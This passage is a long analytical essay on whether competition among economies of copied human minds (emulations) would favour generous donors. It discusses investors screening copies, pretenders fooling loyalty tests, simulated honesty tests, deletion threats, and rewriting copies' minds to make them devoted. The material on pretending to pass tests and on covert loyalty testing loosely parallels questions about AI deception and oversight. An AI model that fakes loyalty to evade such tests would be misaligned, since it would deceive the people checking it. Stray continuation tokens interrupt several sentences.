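If investors fund only donors, anyone who wants to be copied has a reason to pretend to be one. Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 is a real donor, and a test passes every real donor and 1 pretender in 1,000. Out of 10 million candidates, 1,000 donors and about 10,000 pretenders would pass. An investor who funded them all would earn about 0.45%, instead of the 5% from funding only donors.

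A second, independent test would make the group about 99% genuine. But the tests' errors probably wouldn't be independent, since a person who can fool one interviewer may well fool the next.

Pretending can also take a long time to detect. If a copy hands over its 0.10 for twenty periods and then stops, its payments are worth about 1.25, but the investor paid 2.00 to create it. Investors would find it hard to spread this risk by funding several copies of the same person, because if one was only pretending, the others probably were too. Even sincere devotion might fade at a certain age, and then every copy would stop giving at around that age.

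The similarity of copies also helps the investor, who can run one copy for 200 periods, at a running cost of about 200, and see whether it keeps giving before funding a million. Hanson expects emulations to learn about their own futures by watching older copies in the same jobs, and an investor could learn from those copies too. Shulman's proposal to test copies for loyalty also depends on copies behaving alike.

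Hanson suggests that emulations would agree to spend some of their time in simulations they couldn't tell from reality. They would then suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happened, and behave especially loyally. An unguarded chance to keep the money would look like a test. If a copy that failed would lose the rest of its life, which it values at 10, it should hand over 0.10 whenever it thinks the chance of a test is above 1%.

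However, an investor who relies on the threat of deletion has a worker who gives out of fear rather than a wish to give, and the threat must be credible. A country that forbids investors to claim a copy's wages would probably also forbid them to delete a copy for keeping its wages. Copies there could still be tested before they were hired, but once a copy knew it was free, it could safely stop giving.

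### Caplan and Hanson on docile workers

The economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson debated in June and July 2016 whether competition would favour docile emulations. A docile worker might not be eager to donate, but it would probably hand over its surplus if the investor asked.

Hanson drew many conclusions about emulations from the behaviour of ordinary people, but also said that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a review now on his blog Bet On It, Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who would serve them without complaint. He concluded that emulations would be "heavily selected for docility". A reader of Caplan's later post suggested copying people who enjoy servitude, which is close to what Bostrom had in mind.

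Hanson replied on his blog, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. He noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries now accept more ranking and open dominance than most foragers or farmers would have. But he thought extreme submission was implausible, because the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, and threats of pain don't motivate those people.

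Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that research on motivation mostly concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. Caplan agreed with Hanson that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was normally unproductive, but he attributed this to the camps, which existed more to crush enemies than to produce anything. He also argued that owners in the past used threats sparingly because they didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who threatens to kill everyone below the 90th percentile has to kill nine-tenths of the workforce. Testing copies would show an owner what they can do, so the owner could make severe threats and seldom have to carry them out.

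Hanson then looked for evidence on docility in the literature on slavery, but found no direct data. Slave prices in the American South were higher for men, for people with artisan skills, and for slaves whose sellers guaranteed that they were healthy and would not run away. In personality research, he found that docility is associated mainly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive, and to a lesser extent with agreeableness, which makes them more productive in most jobs. The blogger Bradley Hansen, in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), complained that this review was too quick and that some of its historical statements were wrong.

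Neither economist persuaded the other. Caplan checked five random pages of the book and judged it 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson used the same judgements but counted only 63% as wrong, and he attributed half of those objections to Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots. He asked Caplan to name any robot-like workers who were highly productive. Caplan maintained that everything depended on whom employers chose to copy, and that no standard academic theory could settle this. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson added that the first scans would kill the people scanned, so unless they were forced, they must have expected their copies to be treated decently.

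Hanson has the stronger case on whether docile people do better work. One nuclear programme is thin evidence, and Caplan cited no research showing that robot-like people are the most productive in complex jobs. But Hanson says they both agree that competition would favour the most productive combination of people, tweaks and training, whereas an investor wants the highest return, which also depends on how much of the output they can collect. A trait that lowers output by 2% but makes a free worker willing to give away its whole surplus raises the investor's return from zero to 3.9%. Research on today's employees wouldn't show this effect, because employers don't expect staff to hand back their wages.

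Hanson's data on slave prices even lend Caplan some support. Buyers paid more for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, because it made them surer of collecting the proceeds of the slave's work, even though it made the slave no better at that work. Investors who are legally barred from owning workers or collecting their wages might pay for docility for the same reason.

But other people could also ask a free and docile worker for the money. An investor would need someone who gives in to one person and can refuse everyone else, which is probably much rarer than ordinary docility.

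## When lineages pay for their own copies

Now take the outside investor away. A lineage with some savings and no debts can pay for new copies out of what its members earn above their running costs. If it gives a share d of that surplus to outsiders and spends the rest on copies, its numbers grow each period by

growth = (1 − d)(w − c) / k

When lineages pay for their own copies, a bigger gift means fewer copies of the giver, not more as it did when an investor chose whom to copy. With the usual figures (w = 1.10, c = 1.00 and k = 2.00), a lineage that gives nothing grows by 5% a period and a half donor's grows by 2.5%. If both start at the same size, the non-donor's lineage is about 11 times as large after 100 periods.

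Small gifts slow a lineage's growth much less. A lineage that gives away 5% of its surplus, which is less than half a percent of its wages, grows by 4.75% per period. A non-donor needs about 290 periods to become twice as large as the donor.

Spending on comforts slows a lineage's growth just as giving does. An egoist lineage that spends 60% of its surplus on itself grows by only 2% a period, so a lineage that gives away half its surplus slowly overtakes it. Competition here works against all spending, including giving.

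These growth rates can last only while demand for labour keeps up. Suppose demand has stopped growing, and 2% of copies need replacing every period because old minds wear out. (Hanson thinks uploads might go mad, or find it harder to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience.) Non-donors will keep adding copies until the wage falls to 1.04, at which their surplus just pays for replacements. A half donor can replace only half of the copies it loses, so its lineage shrinks by 1% a period and halves about every 70 periods.

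In the growing economy the generous lineage becomes a smaller share of a larger population, and in the stagnant one it dies out. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), an essay partly about uploads, treats these as two senses of being outcompeted. He thinks both would be disasters if the losers were the only ones doing anything worthwhile, because the winners would take resources that the losers could have put to better use.

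### Which savers survive

Economists have long asked a similar question about investors and firms. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select whoever actually makes a profit, whatever reasoning or motive led to it. Blume and Easley (2007) quote him at the start of *Market Competition and Selection*, their survey of the subject.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) contains the sharpest result. It models consumers with different tastes and beliefs over an unlimited time. In any Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, whether a consumer survives depends only on their beliefs and their discount factor, which is the weight they put on the next period's consumption relative to this one's. If two consumers have the same beliefs, the more patient one outlasts the other.

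For example, suppose two lineages have the same beliefs and the same standard (logarithmic) tastes, but one weighs the next period at 99% of the present and the other at 98%. The patient lineage spends 1% of its wealth each period and the impatient one 2%. The impatient lineage's spending falls by about 1% a period relative to the patient one's, and after 500 periods the ratio of its spending to the patient lineage's is about 0.6% of what it was at the start.

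A donor's gifts count as consumption in this calculation. A lineage that can't wait to give vanishes because it is impatient, just as one that can't wait to buy houses would. An altruist who is as patient and well informed as the egoists survives alongside them.

The theorem applies to economies with complete markets, where people can trade in advance for money to be paid in any possible circumstance. Blume and Easley found that it can fail when markets are incomplete, and that what people want can then affect whether they survive. An economy of emulations would almost certainly have incomplete markets. Probably no one would insure a lineage against a worldwide ban on copying, or against thieves running a million stolen copies of it.

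Altruists might do worse than egoists at handling risk. An egoist gets less from a second house than from the first, but someone giving to a very large cause may think that the millionth unit of money does as much good as the first, and so will accept any gamble that makes money on average. Suppose a venture multiplies the stake by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal odds. The average gain is 5%, but a win and a loss together leave 90% of the original money, so a lineage that stakes everything each period shrinks by about 5% in a typical period. If it staked a quarter of its wealth each time, it would grow by about 0.6%.

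Staking a quarter follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes a finding that this is the only investment strategy that grows wealth faster than its rivals at the prices it produces, even in incomplete markets. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected uploads to evolve similar values, roughly risk-neutral over the long term but cautious about each short-term gamble. Altruists who consider only average outcomes would mostly go broke, though not directly because of their generosity.

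### Giving later

An altruist can set d to zero now and plan to give everything away later. Until the giving starts, its lineage grows as fast as any other that reinvests everything. The table shows five lineages over 100 periods at the usual figures, each starting with one copy.

| What the lineage does | Copies after 100 periods | Total given by then |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvests everything and never gives | 132 | 0 |
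| Gives 5% of its surplus | 104 | 11 |
| Gives half its surplus | 12 | 22 |
| Gives its whole surplus | 1 | 10 |
| Reinvests for 90 periods, then gives its whole surplus | 81 | 81 |

The lineage that waits gives by far the most, and still has 81 copies to give with. But the comparison assumes that recipients spend the money at once. If they could invest it at the same 5%, the half donor's gifts would be worth about 239 by the end, and its own 12 copies would have cost about 24 to create. The total of about 263 is the same as for the lineage that never gave. So when recipients can invest equally well, waiting keeps the wealth with someone who intends to give it away but doesn't create more of it.

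The AI researcher Paul Christiano built a hopeful forecast on this kind of reasoning in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He contrasts two stories, one in which self-interested people bargain their way to a world that is good to live in, and one in which altruistic people gain influence and use it. Christiano thinks many people are wrong to doubt the second story on the grounds that competition will eliminate altruism. He argues that anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has the same incentive to survive and gather resources, so natural selection favours patience.

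He then explains why evolution has not already filled the world with patient altruists. His first reason is that animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so they evolved immediate drives, such as hunger and ambition, that happened to lead to descendants. His second is that reproduction copies values badly. A parent who cares about the year 3000 may have children who don't, and a charitable foundation slowly takes on the outlook of the people it can hire. Copying an emulation removes most of this second obstacle.

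Christiano goes further and expects preferences about what happens to oneself, at least on a narrow view of the self, to die out eventually. This is harder to accept for emulations. An ordinary egoist has little reason to save for a time after their death, but an emulation with backups might expect to be around in ten thousand years and save for that. *Why might the future be good?* therefore makes a good case that patient altruists can keep up with patient egoists, but gives much less reason to expect them to pull ahead. If both grow at 5%, their shares of the population don't change.

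Carl Shulman made a related argument in 2012 about civilisations spreading through space. One civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy people, and its neighbour wants only to expand. The first can send out probes at nearly full speed and put off creating happy people until it has reached the furthest galaxies it can. A probe must carry a huge store of information anyway, so the extra instructions for creating happy people later might slow it by one part in a trillion, which would put it a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years. The race also ends eventually, because the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach.

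Part of this also applies to copied workers. A wish to give money away in the distant future adds nothing to the cost of running an emulated brain, just as the instructions add almost nothing to the weight of a probe. But once the last galaxy is settled, a rival can gain nothing more by growing, and a labour market has no such endpoint. An emulation also has to keep wanting to give through however many centuries it experiences first, while a probe can follow a stored instruction on arrival.

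### What can go wrong while waiting

The strategy-stealing assumption is that an altruist can do whatever a ruthless rival does, and differ only in how it finally uses the proceeds. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) examines where this assumption breaks down. He is discussing competition after very capable AI arrives, but most of the weak points he lists would also apply to a lineage of emulations.

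Values can drift during the wait. Bostrom accepts that software can be copied without random errors, by checking each copy against the original before running it. He is much less confident about the effects of growing older, learning, gaining new abilities and meeting new ideas. Suppose each period 1% of the remaining altruists in a lineage lose the wish to give and never recover it. About 37% of the copies are still altruists after 100 periods, and fewer than 1% after 500. The altruistic part of the lineage grows by just under 4% per period instead of 5%, the same rate as if nobody drifted but everyone gave away about a fifth of their surplus.

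At that rate, waiting is still worthwhile. Each further period multiplies the money by 1.05 but leaves only 0.99 of the previous chance that its holder will still give it away. If gifts are equally useful whenever they come, the altruist does better by giving immediately only when drift exceeds about 4.8% a period.

A lineage can also defend itself against drift. Bostrom suggests that an upload could appoint a copy of itself to oversee its changes, with the power to reverse any that the earlier self would have rejected. If one unpaid overseer looks after a hundred workers, the lineage's growth falls from 5% to about 4.5%. Carlsmith points out that some rivals might not care what their successors value, and they would save this expense. A lineage could also restart workers from an archived state, but it would lose whatever skills they had learned since.

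The time to give may also never arrive. At 5% interest, a lineage can always make a larger gift by waiting one more period, so one that always prefers the larger gift never gives. It needs some reason to stop waiting, such as a worsening need or a lower return. Meanwhile, its members spend centuries accumulating wealth. Carlsmith worries that competition pushes agents to value for its own sake what they first wanted as a means. Among lineages that all planned to give, those that came to love accumulating would keep their wealth past the planned date and outgrow those that gave on time.

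Bostrom describes a different obstacle, which would arise even if nobody's values changed. Suppose a thousand lineages all want the poor to have enough to eat. Each knows that its own gift would add little to the total and put it at a disadvantage to the others, so each prefers to leave the giving to the rest. They might all prefer an agreement to give 5% each, but without one they give nothing.

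An altruist may also refuse to do profitable harm. If unscrupulous lineages can earn a surplus of 0.11 by cheating customers, while an honest one earns 0.10, they grow by 5.5% per period instead of 5% and are 1.6 times as large as the honest one after 100 periods. That is a much smaller handicap than giving away half the surplus, but an honest lineage can't remove it by waiting. Carlsmith also mentions that suffering, exploitation and tyranny might turn out to be competitive, and an altruist would count these as harms even when they were profitable.

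Carlsmith thinks the hardest rivals would be those that want growth itself, which he calls "locusts". An altruist and a miser could agree not to waste money on a race, because both want something left at the end. A locust wouldn't agree, since it has no other use for the money. He imagines one burning up a galaxy to reach the next slightly sooner. An equivalent lineage of emulations would use up everything it owned to gain copies a little faster. Like the lineages that copy themselves for pleasure, it would fall behind in the end unless the waste gave it a lasting lead.

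The most serious obstacle for emulations in particular seems to be that they would be human. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that "values" can mean either the strategies a creature survives by, such as its instincts, or the goals it plans towards, which may have nothing to do with its survival. Christiano's and Shulman's arguments are about goals, but much human generosity is closer to instinct. People respond to someone in front of them who needs help, and a person who gives a kidney to a stranger gives it now. A lineage descended from such a person might find it very hard to ignore every appeal for 90 periods. Someone who could ignore them would be a useful ancestor for a self-funded lineage, but an investor with no contract would earn nothing from that person until the wait was over.

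### Kindness that pays for itself

Some writers doubt that competition is as hostile to good values as all this implies. Beren (2026) gives the example of plankton in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk about economies of many competing AI systems. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single best type has replaced the others, because when one type becomes common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks. Beren also argues that human kindness, friendship and anger at cheats came out of fierce competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't.

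The same pressure could act on copied workers. Hanson suggests that large families of standardised workers would be especially good at building reputations. If customers treat all the copies of a lawyer as one person, a copy that cheats a client damages the business of every other copy. An honest lineage might then be able to charge enough extra to offset the advantage that others gain by cheating.

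Beren says this depends on conditions that may not hold. Agents need roughly equal power, gains from trade, good communication, and memories of how others have behaved. They also need limited computing power, because an agent that could work out exactly when cheating would benefit it wouldn't need a general rule against cheating. Emulations meet the last condition fairly well, since they emulate human brains, though fast ones could spend much longer on each decision. Equal power is more doubtful, since a lineage with a million copies and a lineage with three may have little reason to treat each other as equals.

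Even if every condition holds, the argument supports only favours that bring in more than they cost. Such favours are investments, and they raise growth in the formula above. The trait in dispute is giving to strangers who will never return the gift, and that still lowers growth. Carlsmith makes this point about love and friendship, arguing that competition may reward cooperation but that this gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, similarly suspected a "sleight of hand" in calling cooperative drives human values.

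Beren's case is therefore good evidence against a future of nothing but cheats. But it gives little reason to think competition would favour a donor who gives half of everything to outsiders, unless the gift works as an advertisement. Bostrom considers that possibility because people and animals often show off their quality through displays that use up resources. He thinks advanced minds might use auditors instead, much as lenders today check bank statements rather than watches. A lineage could then prove its wealth by letting an auditor inspect its accounts, without giving any money away.

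### Rules that would stop the selection

Secure property rights would help a generous lineage keep its wealth, but not necessarily its share of all wealth. Suppose altruists own half of all wealth, including land and power stations, and give away all the income but never sell the assets. If nobody can take the assets, the altruists stay as rich as before. But if their rivals reinvest and grow their wealth by 5% per period, the rivals become 132 times as rich over 100 periods, and the altruists' share falls from half to less than 1%. Property rights protect the share too only when no new wealth can be created, because rivals can then grow only by buying from owners who choose to sell.

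Bostrom notes both limits. Strict enforcement might protect what his threatened agents already own, but faster-growing rivals would claim nearly everything that nobody owns yet. He also doubts that enforcement would stay strict. The rivals could steal, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour, which would be easier once they were a hundred times richer.

Physical conditions may protect resources in some of the ways that law does. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated an 80% or so chance that war in space would favour defenders, because resources are far apart and whoever arrives first can guard them easily. If so, altruists could stop racing once they had claimed their territory. Emulations on Earth would have less of this protection, since a thief can steal a saved mind without an army.

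Governments could instead change which behaviour is profitable. Suppose every lineage owes a tax of half its surplus and can subtract any gifts to outsiders from the bill. A non-donor pays 0.05 per copy in tax and reinvests 0.05. A half donor gives away 0.05, owes no tax and also reinvests 0.05. Both grow by 2.5%, although a lineage that gives away more than half its surplus still grows more slowly. Bostrom proposes taxes and subsidies of this general sort to protect ways of life that competition would otherwise eliminate.

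The tax fails if it covers only one country. Lineages there grow by 2.5% while non-donors abroad grow by 5%, so the tax removes the non-donors' advantage only within the country. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top level, could control this kind of evolution. It might be a world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces. It would also have to last, because lineages that expected the tax to be repealed would gain by holding back their gifts.

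Carlsmith agrees that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least against locusts. But he is frightened that enforcing them might lead to totalitarian rule, stagnation or an end to experiment, among other things. Capping each lineage at a million copies would require less control than banning lineages with the wrong values, because officials would only have to find and count copies, not inspect minds. Starting from one copy, a non-donor would reach that cap after about 280 periods and a half donor after about 560. After that, giving money away would no longer leave the half donor with fewer copies, unless the richer lineage used its savings to get the cap raised.

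## Egoists who agree to be copied

Somebody has to agree to be copied before an investor or a lineage can pay for the copies. The commenter who defended Bostrom's suggestion in 2015 thought that egoists would make this agreement easy to get. An egoist here is someone who ultimately cares only about their own life, and some egoists would not count a copy's life as their own.

Written out in steps, the commenter's argument is roughly this:

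1. Some people care only about their own lives and regard a copy of themselves as somebody else.
2. Such a person has no reason to mind what happens to the copy, so they will agree to copying with few or no assurances about its treatment.
3. A reasonably large population contains many such people.
4. So an investor can easily find people to copy on almost any terms.
5. Once copying has driven wages down, copies that face starvation will agree to extensive changes to their minds, in return for little more than a promise that they won't be left in abject pain.
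6. So an investor can obtain workers who are eager to donate.

Steps 1 to 4 are mostly sound, but an egoist's consent to being copied doesn't make the copy generous. The argument for donors therefore depends almost entirely on step 5, the last step, which the commenter never stated.

### What the egoist wants in return

An egoist who doesn't care about the copy still cares about herself, so she will want to be paid for any harm that copying does to her. Hanson points out that an upload may dislike the extra competition for work. Suppose copying will push his contract lawyer's wage from 5.00 per period down to 1.10, a loss of 3.90. But if other lawyers are willing to be copied, the wage will fall whatever she does, and she might as well take the investor's money.

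An investor who wants many copies could easily afford to pay her. With the usual figures, a payment of 100,000 raises the cost of creating each of a million copies from 2.00 to 2.10, and the break-even wage from 1.10 to 1.105.

She would also refuse a scan that killed her, as Hanson expects the first scans to do, because she would be dying for a stranger. She would accept only if she were about to die anyway and wanted money to spend first. The earliest emulations would therefore come mostly from people who think they will survive the scan, and many of them would care what happened to their copies.

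The investor may need some of the assurances that the egoist doesn't ask for. An egoist has no reason to check that the copy would find its life worth living, so an investor could spend 2.00 on a copy that looks at its prospects and would rather not go on living.

A court might also refuse to enforce the lawyer's agreement. The overview *Personal Identity* observes that compensating someone for a burden seems apt only if the same person bears the burden and receives the compensation. If she is right that the copy is somebody else, her 100,000 doesn't compensate the copy for anything, and she has agreed to terms that another person will have to live with.

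### The moment after copying

Suppose the lawyer signs at noon. A minute later, two women remember signing. One goes home to her husband, and the other learns that she is the copy and has a job to start.

The copy has the lawyer's character, including her conviction that only her own life matters. But to the copy, "my own life" means the copy's life. Similarly, two runners in a race can both say "I want to win", though only one of them can get what she wants.

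If the copy is free and owes nothing, it will keep its surplus of 0.10, and the investor will lose the 2.00. It wouldn't help if the lawyer had promised that her copies would be generous. The copy shares her belief that an original and a copy are different people, so it will think that somebody else made the promise.

A copy that regards its fellow copies as strangers would also be a bad borrower wherever courts are weak. Hanson suggests that lenders refuse anyone whose fellow copy has deliberately defaulted, but this works best on copies that care about each other. An egoist would worry only about its own credit, not the other copies', and it may never need another loan.

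Where courts do enforce contracts, this kind of egoist is very useful to an investor. The lawyer will readily sign away every copy's whole surplus as a licence fee, because she won't pay it herself. But an investor who can collect that fee doesn't need a donor, so the commenter's egoists are most valuable under the same conditions that make gifts least valuable.

The same thing happens with deletion. Hanson imagines a copy made for a venture that will probably fail but might pay off well. If it fails, the copy runs out of money and its owner evicts it from its hardware. Suppose the copy costs 2.00 and has a one in ten chance of earning 30. The venture earns 3.00 on average, so an investor would like to fund many of them. The lawyer will agree, since she does not care about the nine copies in ten that fail. But each copy will fear eviction as she would fear death, so it has a strong reason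 to hide some of the money to keep running.

Hanson expects competition to favour people who see such an eviction as not much worse than getting drunk at a party and forgetting it. They would lose only their experiences since the last copy was made. That attitude is quite different from indifference to copies, because it has to make the copy accept its own deletion.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

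Whether an egoist cares about a copy depends on what they think counts as survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that most people are wrong about this. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) explains the thought experiment that persuaded him and others, in which a person splits into two.

The person, O, has two successors, A and B, each with all of O's memories and character. If only A had existed, it would seem that O had survived, and the same is true of B. But O can't be both, because then A and B would be the same person, and they are plainly two people. There is also no reason to identify O with A rather than B, so O is identical to neither. Yet this hardly seems like O's death, because each successor has everything that would have counted as O's survival if the other had not existed.

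Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is Relation R, rather than identity. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) quotes his definition of this relation: "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so an old woman can be continuous with the child she once was even if she remembers nothing of her childhood.

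The commenter's argument works only if the egoists reject Parfit's view. Before noon, the lawyer stands in Relation R to both the woman who will go home and the woman who will go to work. If she is an egoist and accepts Parfit's view, she has as much reason to care about the copy as about her own old age, so she will want plenty of assurances before she agrees to be copied.

Parfit's view wouldn't make the copies generous to one another either. Relation R connects the lawyer before noon to each woman, but it doesn't connect the two women to each other in the same way, because neither will remember what the other does that afternoon or carry out a plan the other makes then. An egoist copy would have reason to care about its own future and about any copies later made from it, but no special reason to care about its siblings. This is why Shulman expects an ancestor to want to change its copies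 so that they care about one another.

The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a rule that suits the commenter better. On his view, a later person can be you only if they are your "closest continuer", meaning they continue you more closely than anyone else does, and only if they are close enough. People may weigh memory, body and other factors differently when judging closeness. An egoist who holds this view could agree to a destructive scan, because the emulation would be the only continuer. The emulation could later regard its own copies as other people, because it would continue its earlier self more closely than they did.

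But Nozick also thought that we should care about other continuers in proportion to their closeness, and a new copy is very close. The investor would also have to leave the original running. If the investor switched it off and started two equally good copies, neither would be the closest continuer, and Nozick thought it most plausible that the original would then no longer exist, which the egoist would never agree to.

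### What philosophers and the public think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, academic philosophers considered Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 35% of the 1,575 who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, while 40% thought that the traveller dies. When the question was about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27% of the 1,016 who answered thought that the person would survive and 54% thought that the person would die.

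In an earlier round of the survey, in 2009, 36% of philosophers favoured the view that a person survives the teletransporter, and 31% the view that the person dies. In 2020, the figures for philosophers at comparable departments were 36% and 34%, so much of the apparent change comes from surveying a wider group.

More philosophers accept a psychological theory of personal identity than believe that people would survive uploading. PhilPeople reports that 44% favour a psychological view and 19% a biological one. Some of that 44% presumably doubt that an emulation would be conscious, or that it would be connected to the original in the way identity requires.

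These answers support the commenter's claim that many people would not identify with a copy. However, both questions are about a single successor who replaces the original, as Shulman noted of the teletransporter in the 2009 survey, rather than a copy that runs alongside the original. The survey also doesn't measure egoism, and most people who think that uploading is death presumably care about somebody besides themselves. If half of humanity would see a copy as a stranger and one person in a hundred is a strict egoist, about 40 million people would meet both conditions, and an investor who insisted on one of them would have to settle for someone about 0.9 standard deviations less able. But investors would have little need to insist, since many other people would accept low-wage copying in return for modest assurances.

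The public has had less practice with these questions. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked 128 people to explore a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads through clips from a television series and a video game. Most wanted to remain an original, but 28% would also accept surviving as a copy, and 38% said they would upload if their body were dying.

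The participants' hopes and fears don't sound much like those of strict egoists. They ranked being there for loved ones after death well ahead of uploading's other attractions. A copy that starts work without a family would lack what attracted many of them. Their greatest worry was mental abuse or torture, while being "just a copy or clone" tied for third. People who fear that they could experience an upload's torture themselves would not agree to be copied without assurances.

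The study has no control group, and the clips may have influenced the answers. One story shows an original and a copy both surviving, which could have made the idea seem more natural or more disturbing.

Thornton and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Laakasuo and others, which found that people who score highly for Machiavellianism (roughly, a readiness to manipulate others) look more favourably on mind uploading. If these people were also more willing to volunteer, investors might find selfish candidates quite easily, but they would then have to collect money from thousands of copies of someone inclined to manipulate them.

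Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 people about accidents that split one person into two successors. The participants had to divide compensation money or settle an inheritance, and say who the original person now was. Most relied on memory, personality and other psychological traits, and many identified the original with both successors. Similarly, participants in the studies in *Personal identity and persisting as many* (2018) consistently judged that the same person existed in two places.

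However, most participants in the experiments reported in *Is personal identity intransitive?* did not identify the original with both people when there was any reason to favour one of them. There are many such reasons in an ordinary copying agreement, because the original keeps her home, her job and her marriage. This suggests that people would see the original as the real lawyer, which again supports the commenter.

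It would be unwise to rely heavily on any of these results. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports that many philosophers have come to distrust such thought experiments because they seem to produce inconsistent judgements. A volunteer who calmly describes a copy as a stranger might also feel differently after waking up as the copy.

### Five kinds of worker

The table compares five sets of values. It assumes that each copy is free, owes nothing and has the same values as its original.

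| Whose good the person cares about | Agrees to low-wage copying? | Does the copy give, and to whom? | Does the copy accept deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, with copies as strangers | Yes, for a fee and with few assurances, if the process doesn't kill them | No | No |
| Their own, with every successor as self | Only if the copy's life would be worth living | Only to its own successors | Only if a recent saved state of it will run again |
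| Their lineage's | Yes, if the lineage gains | Yes, to fellow copies | Yes, if the lineage gains |
| Everyone's, impartially | Yes, if the copy would do enough good | Yes, to whoever needs the money most | Yes, if its hardware could do more good in another use |
| The owner's | Yes, if the owner gains | Yes, to the owner | Yes, if the owner gains |

Real people would be mixtures of these. Shulman thinks the best candidates for emulation would be productive and have suitable values and views about identity.

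The egoist that counts its successors as itself might give money to an investor who promised to spend it on more copies. But that would be a purchase, which the egoist could make without the investor. If it saved its 0.10 per period at 5% interest, it could buy a new copy after about 14 periods, and the new copy would owe nobody anything.

An impartial altruist would also disappoint an investor. The altruist will work hard but give the whole surplus to those who need it most, who are seldom shareholders. It might give investors something if it thought that repaying them would persuade them to fund more altruists.

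People can accept deletion without holding an unusual view of identity on which they would survive it. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Similarly, someone who judges actions only by their consequences might approve of replacing one emulation with another that would do more good.

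Only the worker devoted to the owner has the disposition Bostrom described. The egoist who sees copies as strangers may be the easiest of the five to sign up, but once copied, it gives nothing away and resists deletion.

### Turning an egoist into a donor

The commenter gets around this by modifying the copy when it is desperate. An egoist threatened with starvation would probably agree. If it thinks it would survive the change, it expects to gain more life. If it thinks the change would replace it with someone else, it expects to die either way, and the offer of a pleasant final week might persuade it.

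It is less clear that a good worker would ever be so desperate. A copy without debts that earns a wage of 1.10 can pay its running cost of 1.00 and doesn't need to bargain with anyone. If one investor won't let it use hardware unless it accepts modification, a rival would gladly rent it hardware at the normal price. The investor wants to modify the most productive copies, which are the least likely to starve. Emulations also have alternatives to starving that people lack. Another participant in the 2015 discussion imagined storing surplus copies, or running them extremely slowly, until there was room for them. An egoist might prefer that to having its personality changed.

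In the commenter's favour, the investor needs a desperate worker only once. If a single copy agrees to the change and comes out both able and devoted, the investor can copy that worker a million times without having to persuade the new copies.

Shulman expects that most experimental alterations would leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and that only some would make them more productive. He considers it essential to be able to delete the failures and reuse their computing power. Egoists would resist being deleted, but a large investor could afford to keep the failures running. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the law requires the investor to run the 999 failures forever. Each period, this would cost 999 times as much as running one emulation. Spread over a million eventual copies, that adds only about 0.1% to the cost of running each copy. The harm to the 999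 could still be terrible.

The investor might not need starvation. A lawyer who regards her copies as strangers has no selfish reason to object if the investor alters them before they first run, so she could agree to that at noon along with everything else. The copy would then wake up already devoted to the investor. This argument is stronger than the commenter's because it only requires an egoist to give permission, not to be generous.

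Both versions need an odd combination of laws. Donors are worth most to investors in a country that forbids investors to own workers or claim their wages. That country would also have to let investors rewrite a worker's mind with permission from either someone about to starve or someone who regards the worker as a stranger.

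## Giving within a group of copies

A copy can also give its surplus to another copy of the same person. This kind of giving can spread even if nobody owns or rewards the donor, because the recipient probably has the same disposition to give. If the money helps the recipient more than it would have helped the donor, the two can pay for more copies with that disposition than two egoists could. Biologists have solved a similar problem for animals that help their relatives, and most of their solution applies to copies.

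### Hamilton's rule

The biologist Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, worked out when natural selection would favour an animal that harms its own prospects to help a relative. Biologists usually write the condition as

rB > C

where C is what the act costs the helper and B is what the recipient gains, both counted in offspring. The relatedness r is the expected fraction of the recipient's genes that match the helper's because both inherited them from the same ancestor. It is 1 for clones, a half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings, an eighth for first cousins and practically 0 for strangers. A gene for helping siblings can therefore spread only if the help is worth more than twice what it costs, since a sibling has only an even chance of having inherited the same gene.

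Copying an emulation copies its whole mind, so r has to measure shared dispositions here. It is 1 if the recipient is certain to have the donor's disposition, and 0 if the recipient is no more likely to have it than a randomly chosen worker. Two fresh copies of the same donor have an r of 1.

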